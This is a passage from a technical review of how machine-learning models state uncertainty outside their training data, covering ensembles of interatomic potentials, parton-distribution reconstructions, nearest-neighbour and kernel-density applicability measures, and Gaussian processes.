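In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) analyse what the spread of an ensemble measures, using simplified networks in which the hidden units are random and only the last layer learns. Each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, and the networks differ only in their random units. The paper proves that, without regularisation, the average of infinitely many such networks equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide network. The variance across the ensemble is therefore the expected squared difference between the predictions of one ordinary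 network and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger, not how far the prediction is from the truth. Very wide networks will nearly agree, even where the infinitely wide network is badly wrong.

The case for ensembles is stronger if, as is commonly assumed, the random units behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. The variance is then proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard model whose uncertainty depends on where the training data lie. Dern and colleagues doubt that real hidden units behave like this. With enough training examples, a ReLU unit's weighted sums at the training inputs determine its weights, which leaves nothing random about its output elsewhere. Their theory concerns simplified networks, but they cite earlier experiments in which an ensemble of four image networks made much the same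 predictions as one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Another option is a repulsive ensemble, which penalizes its members during training when their outputs are too similar. This helps keep them from learning nearly the same function, which Haußmann and colleagues give as a reason plain ensembles can understate uncertainty. But the members can still differ only in ways their architecture allows.

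### Ensembles of carbon potentials

The most detailed test of these problems comes from materials science. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of a group of carbon atoms, and the forces on them, from the atoms' positions. Researchers use such networks, called interatomic potentials, in place of density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation.

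The dataset contained 4,788 arrangements of atoms, or configurations, with their DFT energies and forces. They came from diamond, graphite and graphene in one or two layers, mostly from simulations of the vibrating materials at 300 to 900 K. Some showed single graphene sheets under up to 3% of stretching or compression. A random 90% of the configurations served for training and the rest for testing. Each network had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units, and Kurniawan and colleagues built four ensembles of 100 models each:

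- Bootstrap: each network learns from a different random resample of the training configurations.
- Dropout: a single trained network makes 100 predictions, each with a random 10% of its units switched off.
- Random initialisation: each network learns from the same data but starts from different weights.
- Snapshots: the ensemble consists of copies of one network, taken at regular intervals late in its training.

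They used the standard deviation of the 100 predictions without recalibrating it, so that the comparison would not depend on a particular recalibration method or calibration set.

On test configurations similar to the training data, the four ensembles did about equally well. Their average error and average spread were similar in size, but the spread was mostly a poor guide to which individual predictions were wrong. The bootstrap ensemble's spread was the best guide, but it often underestimated the errors in the forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that this is because many configurations are successive moments of the same simulation, so different resamples contain nearly the same information and the networks end up too similar.

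The next test varied the lattice parameter, the distance at which the crystal pattern repeats, by up to 10% in either direction for perfect crystals at zero temperature. The energy should be lowest at the natural spacing and rise on both sides. For graphene and graphite, the DFT energies near the natural spacing lay within one standard deviation of the average prediction. Under strong compression or stretching, the predictions diverged from the DFT values, and in many cases the spread of the predictions grew too slowly to cover the difference.

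The predictions for diamond were much worse. Most of the DFT energies lay outside the one-standard-deviation band, whereas a calibrated band would contain about 68% of them if errors were normally distributed. When the crystal was under tension, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising. The networks also mispredicted how diamond vibrates, and even wide bands failed to contain the DFT values for those vibrations.

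With distance from the data, the spread rose modestly at first, more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials, although for graphene and graphite it only became visible when Kurniawan and colleagues extended the range to 20%. Multiplying every spread by one constant would not fix this, because a constant large enough for the most extreme crystals would make the bands far too wide near the natural spacing.

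To find out why the predictions failed, Kurniawan and colleagues compared the surroundings of each atom in the stretched and compressed crystals with those in the training data. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced the description of each atom's surroundings to two numbers that captured 98% of the variance. When these numbers were plotted, strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the main cluster of training points, and the diamond crystals hardly overlapped with the training data. About 18% of the training configurations were diamond, but they came from crystals vibrating around their natural size, whereas a 10% change in diamond's lattice parameter changes its volume by about 30%.

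The networks were therefore extrapolating, which explains the errors but not the small spread of the predictions. Kurniawan and colleagues raised the dropout rate to make the ensemble members differ more and so increase the spread. For diamond under tension, the spread increased and the predicted energies improved, though the researchers regard the improvement as a coincidence. Under compression, the errors and the spread barely changed. At a dropout rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the relevant features and gave a nearly flat energy curve with little spread.

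Kurniawan and colleagues also considered whether the tanh units limit the spread of the networks' predictions. Far from the data, these units reach their limits of −1 or 1, so each network's output stops changing and the spread should level off. In a graphene sheet compressed to a lattice parameter of 2.0 Å, about 19% below its natural value, the units in the last hidden layer were at their limits. At 2.3 Å, where the spread was larger, their outputs were more varied. But the units were also at their limits near the natural spacing, within the training data, so Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the units' limits can't be the full explanation. This counterexample isn't decisive, because training makes the networks agree near the natural spacing whether or not their units are at their limits.

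SchNet, a different type of network that represents atoms and their neighbours as a graph, provides stronger evidence against the tanh explanation. It was also overconfident when extrapolating, and its spread sometimes levelled off even though its activation function has no upper limit. Kurniawan and colleagues also suggest that the models may fail to produce meaningful differences because they have so little information about extreme crystals. This fits the observations but describes them more than it explains them, and they leave the question open.

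### Why assumptions take over where the data end

Other ways of stating uncertainty have the same difficulty. Haußmann and colleagues compared four of them on a single invented curve, with training data from a limited interval:

- a Gaussian process,
- a network with conformal prediction intervals,
- a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights,
- a repulsive ensemble.

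Within the training interval, all four gave similar predictions, and their coverage was close to the stated level. Outside it, their prediction intervals differed visibly. When the test included points from outside the training interval, the coverage of all four clearly departed from the stated level, and their errors were spread more widely relative to the stated standard deviations.

Many curves fit the training data equally well. For example, adding a bump to a fitted curve where there are no data doesn't change its fit to the training examples. The choice between the two curves therefore depends on something other than the data, such as the architecture, the training procedure or an explicit prior. Stated uncertainty covers only the range of curves that these choices make plausible. If the true curve lies outside that range, the intervals can be narrow and wrong.

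An assumption that improves extrapolation on one problem can worsen it on another. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined subnetworks of different depths so that their model could produce more varied shapes. On a sine curve, this cut the average squared error outside the training data from 1.17 to 0.08. On a tanh curve, it raised the error from 0.0018 to 0.0076. The standard network used sigmoid units, which level off just as the tanh curve does, so it already suited that target.

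In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) isolated the effect of one assumption in particle physics. A parton distribution describes how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum, and physicists have to infer it from collision data. Elmer and colleagues simulated 248 measurements from a known distribution so they could check each reconstruction against the truth. The measurements covered momentum fractions x from about 0.07 to 0.75, but predictions for the Large Hadron Collider need values down to about 0.00001.

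They multiplied each network's output by x^α(1 − x)^β to enforce plausible behaviour at both ends. The exponent α started at 1 and barely changed during training, so the predicted curve fell roughly in proportion to x as x approached zero. The true curve fell more slowly, and the difference can become large. Between x = 0.07 and x = 0.0007, a curve proportional to x falls by a factor of 100, while one proportional to √x, which physicists consider plausible here, falls by only a factor of 10.

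Ensembles trained on noise-free data with three different loss functions gave almost the same curve. All three matched the truth within the range of the data but missed it below 0.07, where their bands did not cover it. Since the data had no noise and the choice of loss made almost no difference, Elmer and colleagues attribute the error to the assumed exponent. In a test on noisy data, changing α from 1 to 0.5 barely affected the curve where there were data but substantially changed both the curve and its band below 0.07.

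The same factor affected Gaussian processes even more clearly. It multiplies their uncertainty as well as their predictions, so their uncertainty bands shrink to zero at both ends by construction, and at small x the bands did not contain the true distribution. Someone who saw only the bands might conclude that the data determine the distribution most precisely where there are no data.

Indirect checks may not reveal such an error. Elmer and colleagues used their reconstructions in predictions for simulated measurements at HERA, a former electron–proton collider, including some below x = 0.07. The Gaussian process passed this test easily, even though its uncertainty band misses the true distribution at small x. They point out that this distribution contributes little to the measurements, so the test is a weak check on the uncertainty.

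### Ensembles that widened as they should

One ensemble in the parton study did become substantially more uncertain below x = 0.07, and its uncertainty band covered the truth. Each of its 100 networks trained on a separate copy of the data with fresh random noise added, and the loss function accounted for the size of the measurement errors and the correlations between them.

Both the better loss and the separate noisy copies seem to have mattered. An ensemble trained on the same noisy copies with an ordinary squared-error loss still had a narrow band at small x. An ensemble with the better loss but only one noisy dataset for all its networks was overconfident even within the range of the data, where its error was 2.8 times what its spread implied. With separate noisy copies this ratio was 0.74, where 1 would be ideal. Networks that start from different weights but learn from the same measurements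 all fit the same noise, which gives them another error in common. These ratios come from a single simulated dataset and would vary somewhat with another. The band at small x also still depends on the assumed exponent.

A learned noise variance, by contrast, gave a very wide band everywhere on noisy data, including where measurements were plentiful, so the band's width at small x was not a response to missing data. Elmer and colleagues regard the wide band as a sign that the loss function didn't match the data, because it treated correlated measurement errors as independent.

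Ensembles can also respond to a gap in the training data. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, with a central square of points removed. Their ensembles' members roughly agreed that the outcome was uncertain where the classes overlapped, and tended to disagree where there were fewer data. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty in the empty square appeared as noise instead, which would wrongly suggest that more data there would not help.

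The spread of the carbon ensembles also rose when the crystals first left the region of the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that a rise in spread can indicate that a model is extrapolating, but not how far. A low spread can mean either that the model is within the region of the training data or that it is so far outside that the members agree again. They therefore recommend checking directly which regions the training data cover, and collecting more data where coverage is poor.

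## Nearest-neighbour distance and other measures of local data density

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend checking directly which regions the training data cover. One way is to measure how far a new input lies from the most similar training examples. This needs no labels and works with any model, but the result depends on the distance measure, and a large distance does not always mean a large error.

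### The procedure

A nearest-neighbour measure reduces the distances between a new input and its k nearest training examples to a single number. These distances are measured in a chosen space, such as the original measurements or the feature vectors of a trained network, with its dimensions put on comparable scales. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) describes several ways to summarise the distances, including the smallest distance, the distance to the k-th neighbour and the mean of the k distances. If the three nearest examples are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 away, these summaries are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6.

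Another measure averages the vectors from the input to its neighbours and takes the length of the average. An input with a neighbour at distance 1 on each side scores 0 because the vectors cancel. An input with two neighbours at distance 1 on its right scores 1, although the mean distance is the same. The measure therefore helps distinguish a hole in the data from the edge of the data.

A distance of 0.6 means little until it is compared with the distances of held-out examples from the same source as the training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the held-out distances. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold that accepts about 95% of familiar inputs. The training examples would be a poor reference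 because each is its own nearest neighbour, and even if that match is excluded, a network may place its training examples closer together than new ones.

A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of inputs even if nothing has changed, so a single flag is weak evidence of a problem. But if 20% of a large number of inputs exceed the threshold, the population has almost certainly shifted.

### From distance to density

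Suppose that the k-th nearest of n training examples lies at distance r. A ball of radius r around the input then holds a share k/n of the examples. In d dimensions, the ball's volume is V · r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions). Dividing the share by the volume gives an estimate of the density:

density ≈ k / (n · V · r^d).

The estimate is good if the density is roughly constant within the ball.

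With n = 1,000 training points in two dimensions and k = 10, an input whose 10th-nearest neighbour is 0.1 away has an estimated local density of 10/(1,000 × π × 0.1²) = 0.32. If that neighbour is 0.5 away, the estimate is 0.013, so a distance 5 times as large reduces the density by a factor of 25. In 20 dimensions, the distance only has to grow by a factor of 25^(1/20) ≈ 1.17 for the same reduction. An input in a much sparser region may therefore be only slightly further from its neighbours.

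This doesn't change the ranking, since a larger radius still means a lower estimated density. The bigger problem is that in many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose that 1,000 examples are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. A circle that holds ten of them must cover about 1% of the area, so its radius is about 0.056. In a 20-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, a ball that holds ten examples needs a radius of at least 0.95. The ball then averages the density over much of the dataset, and the examples in it may be a poor guide to the outcome at its centre.

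Real inputs, such as photographs with thousands of pixels, usually vary in far fewer independent ways than they have coordinates, and the relevant d is that smaller number. Nobody knows this number exactly, so the formula is more useful for ranking inputs by density than for computing the densities. If d were 2,048, the full dimension of the feature vectors that Sun and colleagues used on ImageNet, a 25-fold difference in density would correspond to a 0.16% difference in radius.

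Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. Real unfamiliar inputs may not be, and the theorem doesn't cover whether the model's prediction is right.

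### Choosing k, the scale and the space

With k = 1, a single stray training example can make an otherwise empty region look covered. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, note that the distance to the nearest example is the same whether that example is isolated or part of a dense group. Their software now also reports the local density of training points, as described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024). A larger k gives a steadier density estimate, with a relative error of roughly 1/√k (32% for k = 10 and 10% for k = 100), but it also brings in examples from further away.

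Sun and colleagues tried values of k, the number of neighbours, from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they searched only a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10. This is because the density formula depends on k and the number of images searched, n, only through the ratio k/n. The distance to the k-th neighbour and the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours worked about equally well. Roschewitz and Glocker used the mean distance to 25 neighbours, which they expected to be less sensitive to outliers, and found that the number of neighbours made little difference.

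The scale of the inputs often matters more. If one input is age in years and another is income in dollars, the distance between two people is almost entirely their difference in income. People usually correct for this by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This treats all inputs as equally relevant, so Meyer and Pebesma also multiply each one by its importance to the model, measured by how much the error grows when they shuffle that input's values. They point out that the choice of units is still partly arbitrary. Replacing an input with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can change the distances considerably.

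Network feature vectors are commonly divided by their length. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that this step lowered the share of foreign images mistaken for familiar ones by 61 percentage points. Without it, familiar images were further from one another because their feature vectors tended to be longer. Roschewitz and Glocker found that the same step made little difference, but they were estimating accuracy rather than detecting foreign images. Their networks also had ordinary training, whereas Sun and colleagues used contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

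Dividing feature vectors by their length also discards information. As an input is scaled up, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, its feature vector in a ReLU network eventually grows in a nearly fixed direction. The distance between its normalised vector and those of the training data therefore stops growing, however extreme the input becomes.

Distance between raw pixel values is usually a poor measure of how similar two images are, because moving an object by a few pixels can change most of the values. The last layer of a network groups images by content, but it may have discarded the information that makes a new image unusual. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, therefore measure distance at several layers as part of a recalibration method described in a later section.

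### Other measures of density

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, turn the result into a dissimilarity score:

dissimilarity = 1 − (density at the input) / (highest density at any training example).

One density score places a bump, or kernel, of limited width on each training point. The score is 0 where the training data are densest and exactly 1 for every input that no bump reaches, whether that input is just outside the data or extremely far away. Bumps that never quite reach zero can distinguish these inputs, but both kinds require choosing a width, and a single width may be too large for dense regions and too small for sparse ones. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty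 Quantification* (2025) combines kernels with nearest neighbours to judge predictions about atoms, after compressing the description of each atom's surroundings into fewer dimensions.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x lies from the mean μ of the training data, in standard deviations and with allowance for correlations between the inputs:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. It can recognise a tall person with a very low weight as unusual even if the height and the weight are each common. The leverage of an input in linear regression grows with D². But a mean and a covariance describe only a single oval cloud. If the training examples form a ring, the empty centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Schultz and colleagues raise the same objection to the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training data.

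For classifiers, one measure is the distance from an input to the nearest class mean. Sun and colleagues compared this with the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from other collections. The table shows the share of images from other collections that each measure accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, so lower is better.

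| Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | 50th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 60% | 9% | 28% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45% | 68% | 19% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 55% | 6% | 25% |
| Textures | 66% | 23% | 27% |
| Places | 62% | 84% | 48% |
| Average | 58% | 38% | 29% |

Mahalanobis distance was best on three collections and worst on the other two. Tests showed that the feature vectors of each class didn't follow a normal distribution, which may explain some of the method's failures. Nearest-neighbour distance was more consistent, but its advantage was less clear on ImageNet, where it accepted 55% of foreign images on average, compared with 67% for softmax confidence. The whole improvement came from pictures of textures, of which it accepted 11%, compared with 68% for softmax confidence. On the three collections of nature photographs and scenes, it was about as good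 as softmax confidence or slightly worse. Contrastive training lowered the average for nearest-neighbour distance to 38%.

Generative models learn to produce data like their training set, and some can compute the probability density of any input. This density offers another measure, but it can be misleading. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

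Part of the reason is how density behaves in high dimensions. A standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet nearly all its samples lie about 32 units away from it. Similarly, a smooth, nearly uniform image can have a higher density than any ordinary photograph, although no such image occurs in the data. Nearest-neighbour distance can mislead in the same way. Two samples from the normal distribution are typically about 45 units apart, so the centre, at 32 units, looks more familiar than a genuine sample. This is probably also why Sun and colleagues had to normalise their feature vectors, as the shorter vectors of foreign images put them nearer the centre.

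One can also train a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from a batch of new ones, as Kang and colleagues did to measure shift. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a probability p that an input is new, then p/(1 − p) estimates the likelihood ratio. For example, p = 0.8 means that such inputs are about four times as common in use as in training. The classifier can learn which differences separate the two sets, so nobody has to choose a distance. But it needs a batch of new inputs, and it needs retraining whenever the population changes. It also measures only relative density, so an input that is equally rare in training and in use gets a ratio of 1, even if the model has almost no examples near it.

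Makers of environmental maps often use Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index, which divides the weighted distance to the nearest training example by the average distance between training examples. In one of their examples, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07. Meyer and Pebesma call the part of a map where the index stays below a threshold the area of applicability. The model's average error there should match the error found by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn and predicts it from the rest.

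Meyer and Pebesma first set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the index among the training examples. The later version, described in *waywiser* (2023), takes the 75th percentile and adds 1.5 times the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) uses this rule to decide where in the Carpathian Mountains a model of old-growth forest is likely to apply.

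### Tests on maps and materials

A measure that identifies unfamiliar inputs is useful for calibration only if models make more errors on those inputs than their confidence implies. The first step is to test whether distance from the training data predicts error.

Meyer and Pebesma did this with simulated maps of Europe, on which they knew the true value everywhere. In one example, they trained a random forest on 50 random locations and predicted the rest of the map. The correlation between the dissimilarity index and the absolute error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The root mean squared error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, while cross-validation had estimated 0.08. These figures imply that only about 4% of the map lay outside the area but contributed around half of the total squared error. The disagreement among the forest's trees did not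 match the pattern of errors.

The simulation is a favourable test for distance, because the true values were an exact function of the inputs. When outcomes are noisy or inputs are missing, more of the error is unrelated to distance, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker correlation. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) supports the practical conclusion. When a model had to extrapolate, even cross-validation schemes designed for new regions overestimated its accuracy. The estimates were closer to the true accuracy within the area of applicability.

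Schultz and colleagues tested whether density predicts both error and calibration. They used one synthetic dataset and four materials datasets, which covered properties such as the strength of steel and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. On each dataset, they trained four types of ensemble: random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and linear regressions. They tested the ensembles on random held-out cases and on whole clusters of similar cases left out of training, then sorted the test cases into ten groups by kernel-density dissimilarity.

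Errors generally grew with dissimilarity. In 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, a single cut-off perfectly separated the groups where the model beat a constant prediction from those where it didn't. As Schultz and colleagues acknowledge, they chose each cut-off on the same ten groups, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. Individual errors were harder to predict. Ranking cases by dissimilarity was informative in all 20 combinations, but in 7 of them the best cut-off by their score accepted practically every case.

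To check calibration, they divided each error by the stated standard deviation. For a calibrated model with normal errors, the results should follow a standard normal distribution, and the area between the actual and ideal cumulative curves measures the miscalibration. They counted a group as acceptable if its area was smaller than that of a naive model that always predicts the mean with the same standard deviation. With random forests, dissimilarity separated acceptable groups from unacceptable ones perfectly on all five datasets, but with neural networks it did so on only one. On the other four, the networks' uncertainty was no better calibrated than the naive model's for about 80% of cases or more, and density can't identify badly calibrated cases very well when most cases are badly calibrated.

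Smaller tests provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) studied models that search for a formula to fit the data. They plotted one model's errors against kernel density and found that the errors were slightly larger in sparse regions. The errors also tended to grow with distance from the centre of the training data. But the plots cover only one run on one dataset and don't give a correlation.

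*A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) compares a random forest with a hybrid of a Gaussian process and extreme gradient boosting. Both models predict how far the strength of thin curved shells falls short of theory. The paper sorts the predictions into five groups by distance to the nearest training example. The random forest's errors were more sensitive to this distance than the hybrid's. Since the distances were the same for both models, no single rule for estimating error from distance could fit both.

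Khurshid and colleagues stress that such relations hold only on average, so an input near the training data can still have a larger error than a distant one. They compared eight measures across seven regression models and five datasets, and the best was the spread of a Bayesian neural network's predictions rather than a distance. Unlike a distance between inputs, this spread also reflects what the model has learned. But they used ordinary test sets, which probably contain few inputs far outside the training data. For such inputs, the spread of an ensemble can stop growing with distance.

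### Estimating accuracy after a shift

Roschewitz and Glocker tested distance on the practical problem of estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. An existing method chooses a confidence threshold on held-out data. If the classifier is 90% accurate there, the method sets the threshold so that 10% of the held-out cases fall below it. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new cases above the threshold. The method overestimates accuracy if the classifier becomes overconfident after the shift.

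The correction also counts a case as wrong if it is too far from the training data. It uses a separate distance threshold for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the shifts tested.

| Shift | Confidence only | Confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
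| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.2 | 9.1 |

Across all 13 tasks, the median reduction in error was 30%. The distance check also reduced the error of a method that estimates accuracy from the agreement between two networks, by a median of 13%. Nearest-neighbour distance generally worked better than Mahalanobis distance, though either was better than no distance check on nearly every dataset.

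The check made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras, where the held-out data lacked some of the species and so did not represent normal distances well. It can also be too strict. It could reject many of the paintings, cartoons and sketches merely because they looked different, which made the estimated accuracy too low.

These results are only indirect evidence about individual cases. The check can only lower an estimate, and the original estimates were often too high, so rejecting the same number of cases at random might have achieved part of the improvement. The experiment does establish that the share of distant cases helps to predict how far accuracy has fallen. Roschewitz and Glocker also plotted one network's features for the tissue slides and found a region with few held-out images and many new ones, most of which the network misclassified.

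### When distance misleads

Irrelevant inputs can hide a relevant difference. Suppose a model has 20 independent, standardised inputs, of which only one affects the outcome. The squared distance between two typical people averages 40, or 2 per input. For someone who is four standard deviations above the mean on the relevant input and typical on the others, the squared distance to a typical training example averages 55, so the distance rises from about 6.3 to 7.4, or by 17%. With 200 inputs, the same person would be only 2% further away than usual.

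Having many features may be less of a problem in real datasets, because their features are correlated. Schultz and colleagues increased the number of features in one dataset from 25 to 1,000, most of them of little use to the model. The score for separating good predictions from bad ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.09 lower with the larger feature sets than with 25 or 50 features. They recommend measuring density only after removing features that don't improve the model.

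Network features can have the opposite problem, feature collapse, where the network maps very different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. Training rewards a classifier for separating its classes, not for preserving other differences between inputs. For example, suppose each input has two coordinates, both between 0 and 1 in training, and the label depends only on the first. The network may learn a feature equal to the first coordinate and ignore the second. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 50) then have the same feature, so the distance between them in feature space is zero.

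Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, demonstrate the problem on two interlocking crescents of points, where an ordinary network placed unfamiliar points close to the training points in feature space. If the features no longer distinguish unfamiliar points from training points, no choice of k or threshold can restore the distinction. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that one has to constrain the network itself, which the next section covers.

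Collapse can be harmless. If the second input in the example never affects the label, ignoring it is correct, and a distance that included it would cause false alarms. But ignoring it is dangerous if it starts to affect the label above 10. The training data contain no values above 1, so they can't be used to determine which is true. A good distance should ignore irrelevant differences and keep relevant ones, but outside the training data one often doesn't know which differences are relevant.

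Duplicated data make a region look better covered than it is. If a dataset contains ten nearly identical scans of one patient, the ten nearest neighbours of a similar scan may all come from that patient, and the high density reflects a single case. Near-duplicates also distort the threshold. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in clusters of ten around 50 locations. Random cross-validation usually left close neighbours of each held-out point in the training set, so it gave a typical error of 0.021 and a small area of applicability. When they held out whole clusters, the error was 0.039 and the area was considerably larger. Both estimates were roughly right for their own areas, where the true errors were 0.024 and 0.043, but the small area excluded many places where the model was fairly accurate. Measuring each example's distance only to examples from other patients or places,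 and holding out data in the same groups, avoids this problem.

Even a perfect measure of density would sometimes mispredict accuracy. The frozen-puddle classifier can be right far from its training data, and a change in P(Y|X), such as the one the new drug caused, can make a model wrong where its data are densest. Confidence should also be low for ambiguous cases, however many neighbours they have.

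### Why a distance is not yet a probability

A threshold based only on distances measures how unusual an input is, not how likely the prediction is to be right. The distance check of Roschewitz and Glocker in effect assigns an accuracy of zero beyond its threshold, which is useful for detecting a failing model but would be a badly calibrated confidence for most inputs. A stricter threshold can also reject many familiar inputs. In one dataset, Schultz and colleagues had to reject 80% of the materials from chemically familiar groups to ensure that 95% of the accepted materials came from those groups.

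Estimating a model's accuracy at a given distance from the training data requires labelled cases at that distance, and a random held-out set contains few distant ones. Holding out whole clusters, as Schultz and colleagues did, provides more of them, but only if the data contain distinct clusters. In a version of their synthetic data without distinct clusters, the held-out cases were too similar to the rest to set a useful cut-off. Even well-separated clusters may not differ from the training data in the same ways as the inputs the model receives in use.

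## Models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data

Distance-aware models account for an input's distance from the training data in the prediction itself, rather than flagging unusual inputs separately, so their stated uncertainty rises with that distance. How fast it should rise depends on how quickly the true outcome can change away from the data, which every method has to assume.

### Gaussian processes

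The classic distance-aware model is the Gaussian process. It treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = V × exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

V is the prior variance, the model's uncertainty about the function before it has any data. The length scale ℓ sets how far an example's influence reaches. The correlation between two function values is 0.61 when their inputs are ℓ apart, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ.

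After training on n examples with noise variance σ², the variance of the function at a new input x is

variance(x) = V − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*,

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and k\* holds those between x and each training input. The second term is the uncertainty that the data have removed. Far from every example, all the entries of k\* approach zero, so this term vanishes and the variance returns to V. The predicted mean, k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, returns to zero, the usual prior mean. An interval for a new outcome also has to include the noise variance σ².

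The training outcomes y do not appear in the variance formula. They affect the uncertainty only through the choice of V, ℓ and σ², so a bad choice can make the intervals wrong even though they widen with distance.

The prior variance also caps the uncertainty. Suppose we fit a Gaussian process with V = 1 to y = x² using data between 0 and 1. If its length scale is short, its 95% interval at x = 3 runs from about −1.96 to 1.96, but the true value is 9. The cap matters less for a binary classifier, because a mean logit of zero gives each class 50% whatever the variance.

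### A length scale that is too long

A long length scale makes a Gaussian process overconfident because distant examples seem informative. With V = 1 and a single noise-free training point, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). Suppose the true functions have a length scale of 1, but the model uses 5.

| Distance from the training point | Stated standard deviation, ℓ = 1 | Stated standard deviation, ℓ = 5 | Typical error, ℓ = 5 | Coverage of 95% interval, ℓ = 5 |
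|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.27 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 95% |

The model is most overconfident fairly close to the training point and well calibrated far away, so testing it only on very unusual inputs would not reveal the overconfidence.

With more data, one can estimate the length scale, usually by choosing the value that makes the training outcomes most probable. But this estimate reflects how the function varies where the examples are. If patients' risk rises almost linearly between ages 30 and 70, the estimated length scale will be long, and the model will be overconfident that the line continues after 70.

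An exact Gaussian process calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. Distances between raw pixel values are also a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so most recent methods measure distance between the feature vectors of a neural network.

### A Bayesian last layer

The simplest such method changes only the last layer of a trained network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace that layer's fixed weights with a normal distribution centred on them. In a two-class network, the logit for an input with feature vector φ then has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀCφ, where μ is the vector of trained weights and C is the distribution's covariance matrix.

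The stated probability is the average of the logistic function s over this distribution of logits. The average has no exact formula, but a good approximation takes three steps:

1. Replace s(a) with Φ(√(π/8) × a), which has nearly the same shape. Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below c.
2. The average is then the probability that Z − √(π/8) × a is negative. This difference is normal with mean −√(π/8) × m and variance 1 + πv/8, so the probability is Φ(√(π/8) × m / √(1 + πv/8)).
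3. Replace Φ with s again. The result is s(z), where

z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

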